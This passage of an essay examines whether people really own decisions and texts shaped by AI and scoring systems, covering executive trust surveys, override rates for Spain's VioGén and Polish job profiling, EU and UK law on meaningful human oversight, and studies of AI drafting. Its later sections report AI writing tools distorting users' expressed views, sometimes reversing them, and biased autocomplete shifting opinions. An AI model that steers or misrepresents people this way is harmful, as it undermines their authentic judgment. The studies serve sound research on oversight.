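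Elliott suggests that the difference comes partly from the work each group does. AI is good at summaries and high-level answers, which are much of what a leader needs, while workers deal with specifics and see its mistakes. This is his interpretation, but it makes sense in the branch case. The manager sees a clear page about Branch 7, while the person who runs its till might see at once that the tool has counted the weeks when a burst pipe closed the shop as a fall in demand. Leaders may then trust AI more because they are less able to notice its mistakes.

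He also blames pressure to be quick and have all the answers, and says that AI suits leaders who are "seldom wrong, never in doubt". Even an executive who trusts AI over herself can still seem to fit that description, because she can defer to it in private and then present its answer with complete confidence. Her staff would see a decisive leader and not know that the judgment came from AI.

Charter's result doesn't separate trust on questions of fact, such as next quarter's sales, from trust on questions of value, such as what the company owes its staff. The survey also left out people who don't use AI at work, presumably including many who trust it least. Peck points out that it measured reported trust, not whether executives follow AI advice when making important decisions.

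Attitudes towards AI can still affect how people use its advice. ITPro describes research at Lancaster University in which people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Those with more positive attitudes towards AI did worse, but only when their guidance came from AI rather than from people. Few business decisions resemble this task, but the finding gives some reason to take Charter's gap seriously.

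The surveys also compare AI with other advisers. In Confluent's survey, 46 per cent of respondents said they now rely more on AI than on their colleagues' advice, and 65 per cent said that decision-making had become less collaborative. SAP's figure is higher, but it is unclear which advisers AI was compared with. According to the press release, 74 per cent of executives place more confidence in AI for advice than in family and friends. In the infographic, the comparison is with colleagues and friends, and both Fortune (2025) and Batchelder repeated that version. The difference matters because colleagues know the business and family members usually don't, so we would learn very little from executives preferring AI to family for business advice.

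A survey of workers reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *Workplace Trust in AI* asked more clearly which they would follow if a coworker and an AI gave conflicting answers, and 72 per cent chose the coworker. We can't attribute differences between this result and the executives' answers to rank alone, because the surveys asked different questions of different people.

If leaders do consult colleagues less, they may hear from fewer people who would contradict the tool. Elliott describes a finance chief who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and then quizzes her on it, trusting the tool over someone who spent weeks on the work. Using AI to find hard questions is fine, but the finance chief still owns his decision only if a good answer from her could change his mind.

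### Who commissioned the surveys

SAP's press release discusses executives' trust in AI, then the need for reliable data, and then SAP Business Data Cloud, a product that supplies it. In Confluent's results, according to ITPro, 91 per cent of the leaders would feel more confident using AI if real-time data powered it, and 67 per cent planned to invest more in data streaming, which is Confluent's business. Both companies benefit if leaders believe that their rivals already depend on AI and that it needs better data.

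This gives the sponsors a reason to choose questions that make reliance on AI look widespread, and no particular reason to find out whether that reliance is wise. It doesn't make the answers false. As a research and media company, Charter has a less obvious interest in the result, but its question about trust is just as general.

A more useful survey would ask leaders to describe the last time an AI tool recommended against something they had already decided, including what they had decided, the reason the tool gave and what they did next. Leaders might misremember or flatter themselves, but they would at least be describing an actual disagreement.

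### Checking an AI "employee"

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the preliminary paper discussed earlier for its experiment on the feeling of responsibility, also provides evidence of what managers do. Its analysis covered 813 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. They had to find mistakes themselves in documents they were about to approve, and no one disagreed with them.

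Wiles and colleagues gave each manager 20 minutes to review up to five documents, all containing errors the researchers had planted. Managers in human resources reviewed job descriptions, and those in finance reviewed budgets. The researchers randomly assigned the managers to three equal groups. They told one group that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used, another that they came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the third that they came from Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same in all three groups, so any difference in the checking came from the label.

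Across the whole sample, the label had no detectable effect on any of the main outcomes. Differences appeared among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. In the initial survey of 1,261 managers, 23 per cent worked in such organisations. The estimates for that group were roughly as follows.

| | Draft from an "AI tool" | Draft from an "AI employee" |
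|---|---|---|
| Review score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Requested further review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility given to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share of responsibility given to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The review score, known as F1, combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of her flags that were correct. If a document has ten errors and she flags eight passages, four of them correctly, she has caught 40 per cent of the errors and 50 per cent of her flags are correct. Her score is 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 + 0.5), or 0.44, the same as this group's average with the "AI tool" label. With the "AI employee" label, the average fell to 0.37, which the press reported as a 16 per cent drop in error-catching. Managers given that label missed more errors and also raised more false alarms.

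Managers' requests for further review are harder to interpret. When a second review was free, almost everyone wanted one, so Wiles and colleagues also offered it with money at stake. Managers who requested it earned a reward if they had caught fewer than half the errors and paid a penalty if they had caught most of them. Those who thought they were checking an AI employee's work requested it more often, and they had also caught fewer errors. They may have known they had checked badly and been right to ask for help. A manager who only skims a lease and then sends it to a lawyer is still directing the decision. But they may instead have checked less because they expected someone else to do it, and if everyone who handles a lease does that, nobody examines it.

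Wiles and colleagues use a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole to explain what might be happening. Formal authority is the right to approve something, while real authority is effective control, which comes from initiative and information. The manager who signs at ten to five keeps the formal authority to close Branch 7, but the real authority passes to the tool. Calling the tool an employee may make this easier to accept, because people expect employees to answer for their work. One manager Wiles and colleagues interviewed about AI mistakes said, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." But this shifts the blame to something the company can't penalize.

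This result calls for caution, partly because the group was probably small. If the share of managers with AI on the chart was about the same in the experiment as in the survey, the group had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. Because the labels were randomly assigned, differences within that group can reasonably be attributed to them, but the random assignment doesn't show why these managers reacted and others didn't. Their firms were larger on average and more often in technology or financial services. Wiles and colleagues tested company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI as explanations, but none of them reproduced the pattern.

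The experiment also suggests that surveys of managers' attitudes to AI can miss changes in what managers do. Wiles and colleagues asked managers how much authority companies should give AI to decide without human intervention, and found little evidence that the label changed their answers. But in firms with AI on the organization chart, the label did change how well managers checked the work.

### The workstream that AI advised against

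Senior Executive's *When AI and Experience Clash* (2026) collects ten professionals' accounts of disagreements between people and AI systems. Rishi Kumar, chief transformation officer of AI and digital at Matchingfit, describes a large business change programme in which an AI recommended giving one strand of work lower priority because historical data suggested it would bring little return in the near term. The leaders disagreed because they knew that winning a larger customer and changing how the business operated both depended on that work, and neither appeared in the historical data.

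Kumar says they investigated why they and the AI disagreed rather than simply overriding its recommendation. They concluded that the AI was optimising for past results it could measure, while they were responsible for what happened next. Kumar is describing his own side, and his account has no independent confirmation, but it is a good example of how people can turn a disagreement with AI into a question they can answer.

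Suppose, with invented figures, that finishing the workstream costs another £400,000 and that similar past work has brought in £100,000. On those figures alone, the AI's advice against finishing it is right. Now suppose the customer would be worth £2 million and will sign only if the company finishes the work. If the chance of winning the customer is *p*, the expected return is £100,000 + *p* × £2 million, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 0.15. The leaders can accept everything the AI inferred from past work and still keep the workstream if they have grounds for thinking their chance is above 15 per cent. They can look for those grounds by asking the customer what it needs and who else is bidding.

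Without such an inquiry, the leaders' explanation would be too convenient, because anyone who wants to save a failing project can always truthfully say that historical data misses the future. Their ownership of the decision depends on whether they would have given the workstream lower priority if the customer had told them it didn't need the work. Kumar doesn't describe what they finally did or whether they won the customer, but a signed contract wouldn't show that they had been open to lowering its priority.

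Another account in the collection, by Dileep Rai, a technology manager at the publisher Hachette Book Group, does include a result. Rai describes a product launch for which an AI recommended a low initial stock because similar products had sold slowly at first. Experienced planners expected higher sales because they knew about retailers' commitments and marketing momentum. The team considered both views through a joint review and a set of scenarios, and sales came much closer to the planners' expectations than to the AI's original forecast. The result is encouraging, though it comes from only one launch.

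Siding with the people isn't always right, either. Sathish Anumula, an architect of business systems at IBM, describes an AI that predicted that a key machine would fail within days. Engineers who had worked with the machine for years disagreed. The team investigated and found an early problem that neither the AI nor the engineers had fully identified. The company might have missed the problem if it had simply accepted the view it trusted more.

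None of the ten contributors describes a disagreement in which the AI was simply right and the people were wrong. Such cases must happen, and one contributor, Edward Morris, complains that most people assume too readily that the human is better. But executives choose which stories to tell about themselves, and few would volunteer one in which they overrode the AI and were wrong, such as by defending a workstream for a customer who never signed. Unlike these accounts, a log of every override would include such mistakes.

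## Officials who may override an AI recommendation but rarely do

Some public offices record both what a computer system recommended and what the official decided, so researchers can count how often officials disagree with the system. In Spain, police who assess the danger to victims of domestic violence reportedly keep the computer's score in 95 per cent of cases. In Poland, job centre advisers changed the computer's classification of a job seeker in just under 1 per cent of cases.

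Both systems calculate a score from answers on a form, which makes them much simpler than the tool that recommends closing Branch 7. But like the manager, the officials receive a finished recommendation that they may reject, and they are responsible for the result either way.

### How a VioGén score becomes a police decision

VioGén, the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for tracking cases of violence by men against their partners or former partners, has operated in most of Spain since 2007. When a woman goes to the police, an officer fills in a form about risk factors such as death threats, weapons and extreme jealousy, and the system classifies the risk of further violence. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, describes how the system gives each factor a weight, adds up the weights of those present and compares the total with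 fixed thresholds. In one earlier version, a total of 21 counted as low risk and 22 as medium.

The developers set those thresholds partly so that the number of cases at each level would match the police resources available. A ministry has good reason to consider its resources, but the developers had thereby decided how much danger justifies how much protection before any officer met the woman.

The current rules are in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025. The officer, never the victim, completes the form and should check the victim's account against witnesses, documents and other sources. The system then assigns one of four levels: low, medium, high or extreme. The officer may not lower the level, but may raise it if signs that the form does not cover make this necessary to protect the woman.

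The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that people who monitor an automatic system usually can't check its calculations as it runs, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. A police officer likewise can't tell whether VioGén gives jealousy the right weight, but she may know something the form has no box for, such as that the man has just found out where the woman is staying.

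Each level brings compulsory police measures that start at once, so raising a score can create work for the officer's colleagues. If she can't arrange all the measures herself, she has to inform the people who control staff and equipment and record the problem in the system. She avoids all this by leaving the score unchanged. The clause that lets her raise the level requires grounds for raising it but not for keeping it. An officer with too many cases therefore has reasons to accept a score whether or not it is right, although fear of being blamed for a death might lead her to raise it.

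VioGén also generates the report that goes to the judge and the prosecutor, with the answers on the form and the resulting level. Martínez, García and colleagues note that judges can use the assessment when deciding on protection orders or pretrial detention. A judge may reasonably assume that a trained officer has considered the score and agrees with it. If the officer merely accepted it, that assumption is wrong and the judge has only VioGén's assessment.

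### Where the 95 per cent comes from

The Eticas audit's figure of 95 per cent for how often officers keep VioGén's score comes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, not from Eticas's own measurements. That study predates both the 2019 questionnaire and the current system. In one passage, the audit gives the figure as 95 per cent of officers, which would be a different finding. The ministry never gave Eticas the data it asked for, and The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that the audit relied on limited information. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had still not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness. The 95 per cent is therefore a rough figure for an older system, and today's rate could be quite different.

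Eticas concludes from this figure that officers are delegating their agency to the system. Critics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* similarly say that few officers have training in gender-based violence and that some of those without it follow the score blindly. They may be right about many officers, but the figure can't establish it.

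One reason is that officers influence the score before they see it, by deciding whether a remark was a death threat or an injury counts as serious. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger can answer the doubtful items accordingly and then accept the result, and the file will show no disagreement. The questionnaire seems to leave plenty of room for this. Over 80 per cent of the women Eticas interviewed described problems with it, such as ambiguous questions or having to answer while in shock, though the sample was small. The low override rate also omits any officer who thought a score was too high but had no power to lower it.

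An override also doesn't prove that anyone thought about the case. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a woman who reported her husband to the Civil Guard and asked for a protection order. VioGén rated her risk as low. Without making further inquiries, the officers recorded it as "not appreciated", then the lowest level. In September 2020, Spain's National Court ruled against the Interior Ministry for failing to protect her adequately. In a simple count of overrides, these officers would appear to have used independent judgment, although they had looked into the case no more than someone who accepts every score.

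The current rules would have prevented that change, since they abolish the "not appreciated" level and allow changes only upwards. There is a good argument for this restriction, because a woman who gets too little protection may be killed. But it also means that an officer with good evidence that a score is too high must still apply the measures, including those that control the man. In that case, she is carrying out the ministry's decision rather than her own.

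### Job seekers in three groups

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. An adviser asked each person a series of questions and chose from fixed answers. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* reports that the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. The computer converted the answers into a score and used it to assign a profile. About 2 per cent of people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third, which gave access to the least help.

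Advisers could accept or refuse the computer's choice, but they refused it in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. They most often accepted it because they lacked the time to consider a case in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, used the Polish system as an example in its September 2025 brief, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The brief describes obstacles at almost every stage. The system's display made it hard for advisers to judge whether a result suited the person. Advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when and how to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from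 higher authorities.

The government presented the profile as advice, but its own aims also discouraged overrides. The labour ministry wanted job centres to make decisions in a more standardised way, and every override is a departure from the standard. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of the system, reports that policy-makers promoted the tool's numbers as "objective" and contrasted them with the "subjective" assessments of frontline staff. An adviser who rejected a profile was therefore choosing what her own ministry called a subjective opinion over an objective one, and might have to defend that choice to a manager who wanted no overrides.

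Whether the advisers abdicated depends on which of these obstacles stopped them. An adviser who has both time and permission to question a profile, but clicks "accept" without looking at it, has abdicated. If her manager has prohibited overrides, the decision was never hers to give up. The manager and the ministry made it, and a file that names her as the person who decided is misleading. Lack of time is an intermediate case. An adviser with ten minutes for each person may use them to judge as well as she can, or she may stop trying because the time is never enough.

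Keeping overrides rare can also be a legitimate aim. Critics of the earlier Polish arrangements complained that the system left room for arbitrary decisions and that help varied from region to region. If two people in the same circumstances get different help because they met different advisers, one of them has a fair complaint. A ministry may reasonably prefer to let a rule decide, provided the rule is good and people can challenge the result, but it can't then cite the adviser as the safeguard against the rule's mistakes.

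In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) found that policy, organisational, professional and technological factors shaped how Polish advisers oversaw the system. A clearer screen would change only the technology, so it would not help an adviser whose manager had told her not to change the profiles.

### What a reviewer needs

The EDPS brief adopts four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 as necessary for effective oversight. The reviewer must have a technical means of intervening, access to the information needed to evaluate the system's decision, and the agency to override it when appropriate. She must also have "fitting intentions", which means she is trying to prevent harm to the people affected. The Polish advisers had the technical means to override the system, but many lacked the information or the freedom to use it well.

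Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why effective oversight depends on employees' intentions as well as their power and understanding. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two did not match. According to the EDPS, employees in theory had the power and understanding to stop a wrong notice, but many processed notices without proper review because management's targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

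Reviewers may also adopt their employer's aims too readily. The brief describes experiments in which the European Commission's research centre studied hiring and lending decisions by 1,400 professionals. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, while others saw recommendations from a system that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. Decisions might therefore be no fairer even if such reviewers often overrode the AI.

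The brief defines human oversight as meaningful when it improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a formality. This definition suits an authority concerned with preventing harm, but it is too narrow to test ownership. An officer who carefully checks a hundred scores and finds them all correct has judged every one, even though she has improved none of them.

### What 95 per cent agreement can mean

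Agreement rates are hard to interpret because they depend on both the quality of the tool and the care of the reviewer. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and override 50 of them, for an agreement rate of 95 per cent. Their other figures could still differ, as in this invented example.

| | Good tool, attentive reviewers | Poor tool, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
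| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 200 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides that corrected a mistake | 45 | 10 |
| Overrides that introduced a mistake | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 10 | 230 |

The reviewers in the second office do no better than if they had picked 50 files at random, because a fifth of their overrides correct a mistake, the same as the share of all recommendations that were mistaken. The office would make fewer wrong decisions (200) if it abolished the review. With the good tool, an office with no review would make only 50 wrong decisions.

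To tell these offices apart, we would need to know which recommendations were wrong, which is very hard to find out in cases like VioGén's. If a woman with a high score comes to no harm, she may never have been in much danger, or the police may have protected her well. A comparison group of women without protection would help settle the question, but nobody could ethically create one.

Eticas tried to get round this by looking at homicides. In the regions that VioGén covers, 126 of the women killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019 had previously gone to the police. Eticas counts the 71 who had received no protection order as women whose danger the system missed. But as Eticas acknowledges, the data reflect the whole process, including the judge's decision, so a judge may have refused protection to a woman whose score was high. The data also leave out every woman who survived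 because she was protected. They show terrible failures, but not whether the score, the officer or the court was at fault.

Other evidence is easier to get. If a log shows that an adviser approved twenty profiles in two minutes, she can't have read the files. A longer time doesn't prove that she did, since she may have left a file open while doing something else. Written reasons are useful if they mention details specific to the case and officials must give them whether they agree or override. If only overrides require a reason, agreeing is quicker, so the rule itself raises the agreement rate.

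It also helps to check whether officials' agreement with a tool changes when the tool hasn't. Eticas cites a 2020 report that Spanish officers relied more on VioGén's scores as the pandemic increased their workload. If this is right, it is more informative than the 95 per cent agreement rate, because a heavier workload would not have made the formula more accurate. Unless the cases had changed, officers were accepting scores they would earlier have questioned. A comparison of Polish job centres could have provided similar evidence. If overrides were common under one manager and absent under another, with similar job seekers, the difference would have come from the managers.

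The most direct check is to plant mistakes, as researchers did in the experiments with chatbots and physicians. An office could add wrong scores to test files, which affect no real person, and see who objects. Ten files would be enough to identify reviewers who miss most mistakes. A reviewer who catches half of all mistakes would miss ten in a row only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰), so someone who approves all ten is almost certainly catching fewer than half. But the planted mistakes have to resemble the ones the tool makes, and reviewers may be more careful when they know that some files are tests.

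None of these checks alone establishes that a decision was the official's own. An adviser might spend twenty minutes on a file and write a page of reasons, yet still have started with the profile's conclusion and looked for reasons to support it. An office could test for this by having a second adviser assess a sample of the same cases without seeing the profiles. If the second adviser disagrees with the profiles far more often than the first did, seeing them probably influenced the first adviser a good deal.

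### When the law treats a decision as automated

European law also has to settle whether a human really made a decision, because people have special rights when no human did. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions, which cover some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises, come with safeguards. For example, when the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

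The European data protection authorities' guidelines require oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Routinely applying an automatic result without any actual influence on it does not count as human involvement. Otherwise, an organisation could escape the rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having someone sign off on the results. The Dutch regulator's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) likewise equates a decision based solely on automated processing with one that lacks meaningful human intervention. The regulator's final guidance followed in July 2025. It requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human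 intervention*.

By this standard, a Polish adviser whose manager prohibited overrides had no authority to change the outcome, even if the software allowed it. The profile she approved would probably have counted as a solely automated decision once the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. Spanish police work falls mainly under a separate EU directive on law enforcement, which has a similar rule. It is unclear how that rule would apply to VioGén, because officers have the authority to raise a score but not to lower it.

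The EU Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the agency argued that it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain how the score came about.

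This differs from the test of ownership because it doesn't consider whether the reliance is justified. A bank that has checked a score's record for years and has excellent reasons to rely on it still draws strongly on it. By the definitions used here, the bank's staff might own their lending policy, while the law treats the score as the decision. The difference makes sense because Article 22 protects the loan applicant, who needs to be able to challenge whatever determined the answer, whether or not the bank was wise to trust it. A high agreement rate is therefore better evidence for a lawyer than for someone asking whether an official abdicated, since it can indicate strong influence even when it can't show carelessness.

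Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as health, reliability or performance at work. A reviewer may have full power to reject a recommendation, but if a profile supplied nearly everything she considered, her involvement is harder to call meaningful. The Act also permits more solely automated decisions than the old rules did, provided that the person affected can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

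Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the design of AI systems, whereas data protection law mostly concerns particular decisions. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

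These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including some decisions about public benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Meanwhile, the EDPS (2026) has published a checklist for EU institutions that calls for more formal and robust oversight, with proper documentation and training, where the risk to people is high.

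Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance. The Polish case supports her second point, since a provider could meet every design requirement in Article 14 of the AI Act and still sell the system to an office whose manager prohibits overrides. Article 26 requires the office to give its reviewers authority, but a regulator could not tell from the software alone whether they have it.

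VioGén may not fall under the Act. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, reads the Act's definition of AI as requiring some capacity to adapt after deployment, which a fixed sum of weighted answers lacks. This reading is disputable, because the definition describes AI systems only as ones that "may" adapt. If it is correct, the Act would require an overseer for a self-adjusting program that ranks job applicants, but not for VioGén, whose score helps determine how closely the police protect a woman from her husband.

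## When AI drafts the words

When an AI tool recommends closing Branch 7, the manager can see the one choice she has to make. The staff announcement that the tool then drafts contains many more choices, most of them harder to notice. Suppose it reads: "Following a sustained fall in sales, we have made the difficult decision to close Branch 7 in March. We will find each of you a role at a nearby branch." The first sentence gives falling sales as the reason, although the manager was mainly worried about the lease. The manager decided to close the branch, but when she corrects the month and sends the announcement, she also promises the staff new jobs that nobody decided to offer.

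The reversal test works better here than the disagreement test, because she had no view about the promise for the draft to contradict. If she would have sent a draft offering redundancy pay instead just as readily, the promise doesn't express her judgment, although she will have to answer for it. She might also have accepted "hard" in place of "difficult", but that hardly matters. People can safely delegate wording when a different choice would have told readers much the same thing and committed the sender to nothing new.

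### From prompt to sending

The manager could have dealt with the promise when writing the prompt, reading the draft, editing it or preparing to send it. A prompt that explains why the branch is closing and what the staff will get leaves fewer gaps for the tool to fill, but the tool still determines how strongly the draft puts things.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately AI-drafted text conveys the opinions people put into their prompts. They asked 1,501 British adults about political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Each person rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected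 their opinion. Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs, without any mention of AI, and gave their impressions of the writers.

The same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when they used AI. Across 20 such scales, readers' impressions shifted by an average of 10.5 points when the AI had seen only the rating and 10.2 when it had seen the list of reasons. When it had the person's whole paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points if it was told to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it. A busy manager would probably give the tool a few bullet points, and these results suggest that they would keep the draft only slightly closer to what she would have written than a rating alone would.

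A draft can even take the opposite side from the writer. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compares human-written texts with counterparts generated by language models. With gpt-5.6-luna, 20.8 per cent of the texts against gun control had a counterpart classified as in favour of it, while 0.6 per cent changed the other way. On the death penalty, 11.2 per cent of the texts in favour had a counterpart classified as against it, and 1.6 per cent changed the other way. Some of these reversals may be classification errors. A person who reads her draft would presumably notice a real reversal, but she could easily miss a small increase in confidence.

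In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, writers edited only 23 per cent of the AI's paragraphs, mostly lightly. They preferred the AI's version to their own 63 per cent of the time, and they weren't just saving effort, because they had already written their own. In about half of those cases, they said the AI's version reflected their opinion better.

They may have been right, because the experiment compared the AI's paragraph with the person's own, and people who write badly can sound less sure than they are. The AI increased apparent confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed relatively unconfident, and by only 2.6 points for those who had already seemed confident. But the AI also made writers seem more extreme, which most of them did not want.

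Warning writers about this distortion did not reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues consider the possibility that writers knowingly accept some distortion in exchange for clearer prose. If so, the paragraph is still theirs, much as a speech is still a politician's when she lets her speechwriter sharpen it. But a general warning may also fail to help people notice the distortion in a particular paragraph, in which case they haven't knowingly accepted it.

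Little depended on these paragraphs, and a manager might edit more carefully if her staff could hold her to every line. Careful editing would be worthwhile because readers act on what they infer from a text. In a follow-up game with real money, readers entrusted an extra 1.56 pence out of 20 to writers who had used AI. The increase was 2.49 pence where the AI had changed readers' impressions most and 0.58 pence where it had changed them little.

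The manager can delete the promise until she sends the announcement. After that, the cashier at Branch 7 may turn down another job because of the promise, and the manager can no longer take it back without harming someone else.

### Suggestions that appear while people write

Some AI tools suggest the next sentence as a person types, so they can influence the writer before there is a draft to review. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side were twice as likely as those without it to write a paragraph supporting that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

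A larger study in March 2026 found a similar effect on other issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the study ran two experiments with more than 2,500 people in total. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. The shift also appeared in people who accepted none of the suggestions, so someone could write every word of an essay themselves and still be influenced by the AI.

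People who change their minds while writing with AI still own their new view if they weighed the argument that persuaded them, such as the suggestion that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. But the researchers had made the AI's suggestions one-sided, and about three-quarters of the people who received them called them "reasonable and balanced". These people may have judged each argument fairly without realising that they were seeing only one side.

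For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased AI assistant, and played back each session so that the writers could explain their thinking. Many had started with their own ideas. When a suggestion appeared, usually after a pause of about two seconds, they stopped looking for the next idea and considered whether they agreed with the one on the screen. If they did, they often accepted it and added examples from their own lives. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

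This is a low standard for deciding what to say. Hundreds of things about Branch 7 are true, and a manager who keeps every true sentence the tool offers lets it determine what the announcement is about. The writers still felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One cited rejecting some suggestions as evidence of not having been influenced. But rejecting suggestions gave the writers no control over which ideas the assistant offered.

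Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's experiment. People with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, presumably because reading suggestions takes time. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. The experiment assigned the assistants at random, so this difference between the groups must come from the assistants. A match between one person's essay and the suggestions could still come from the writer, because the suggestions partly followed what people had already typed. The assistants used an old model that the researchers had deliberately biased, so these results are better evidence of how such influence works than of how strong it is in ordinary products.

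Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea started with him. The manager could likewise first write two lines about why the branch is closing and what she can offer the staff, then compare the AI's draft with them.

### Claiming authorship

People often put their names to AI text without feeling that they wrote it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports two early studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people did not consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text but also did not publicly name the AI as its author. Tailoring the text to the person did not change this effect. People felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

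The gap between feeling like an owner and claiming authorship was wider when participants believed that their ghostwriter was human, and they justified their claims in similar ways in both cases. This makes the finding less damning, because participants seem to have followed the same custom as executives who sign letters that their staff wrote. Readers of such a letter mainly want to know whether the executive stands behind it.

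The writers in the 2026 experiment by Röttger and colleagues had almost the opposite attitude. They knew an AI had written the paragraph, but they often said it expressed their opinion better than their own words did. So a person can say the wording isn't theirs and still endorse the message. The staff of Branch 7 therefore can't learn from a note saying "written with AI" whether the manager means her promise.

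### Messages people sent and regretted

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what people hand over to an AI in real life. It analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of the AI company Anthropic, to find out how often a conversation could leave someone "situationally disempowered", meaning that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

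They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort her view of reality by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort her value judgment by leading her to put economic needs first although she cares more about the forest. Or it might distort her action if she sees the facts and her own values clearly but runs short of time and asks the AI to draft a public comment, and the draft fails to express her position. Drafting raises this last risk most directly.

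The researchers could seldom see what a user valued or did after the conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". They counted actual harm separately, using signs such as a user expressing regret or reporting that they had acted on a false belief. The table combines figures from the study and from Anthropic's summary of it.

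| | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value-judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe action distortion is the rarest of the three severe categories, but drafting isn't necessarily the safest use. A case counts as severe only if someone hands over many decisions across different areas of life. If someone regularly asks Claude what to do about significant but isolated decisions, the case is moderate, and at that level action distortion is the most common of the three categories.

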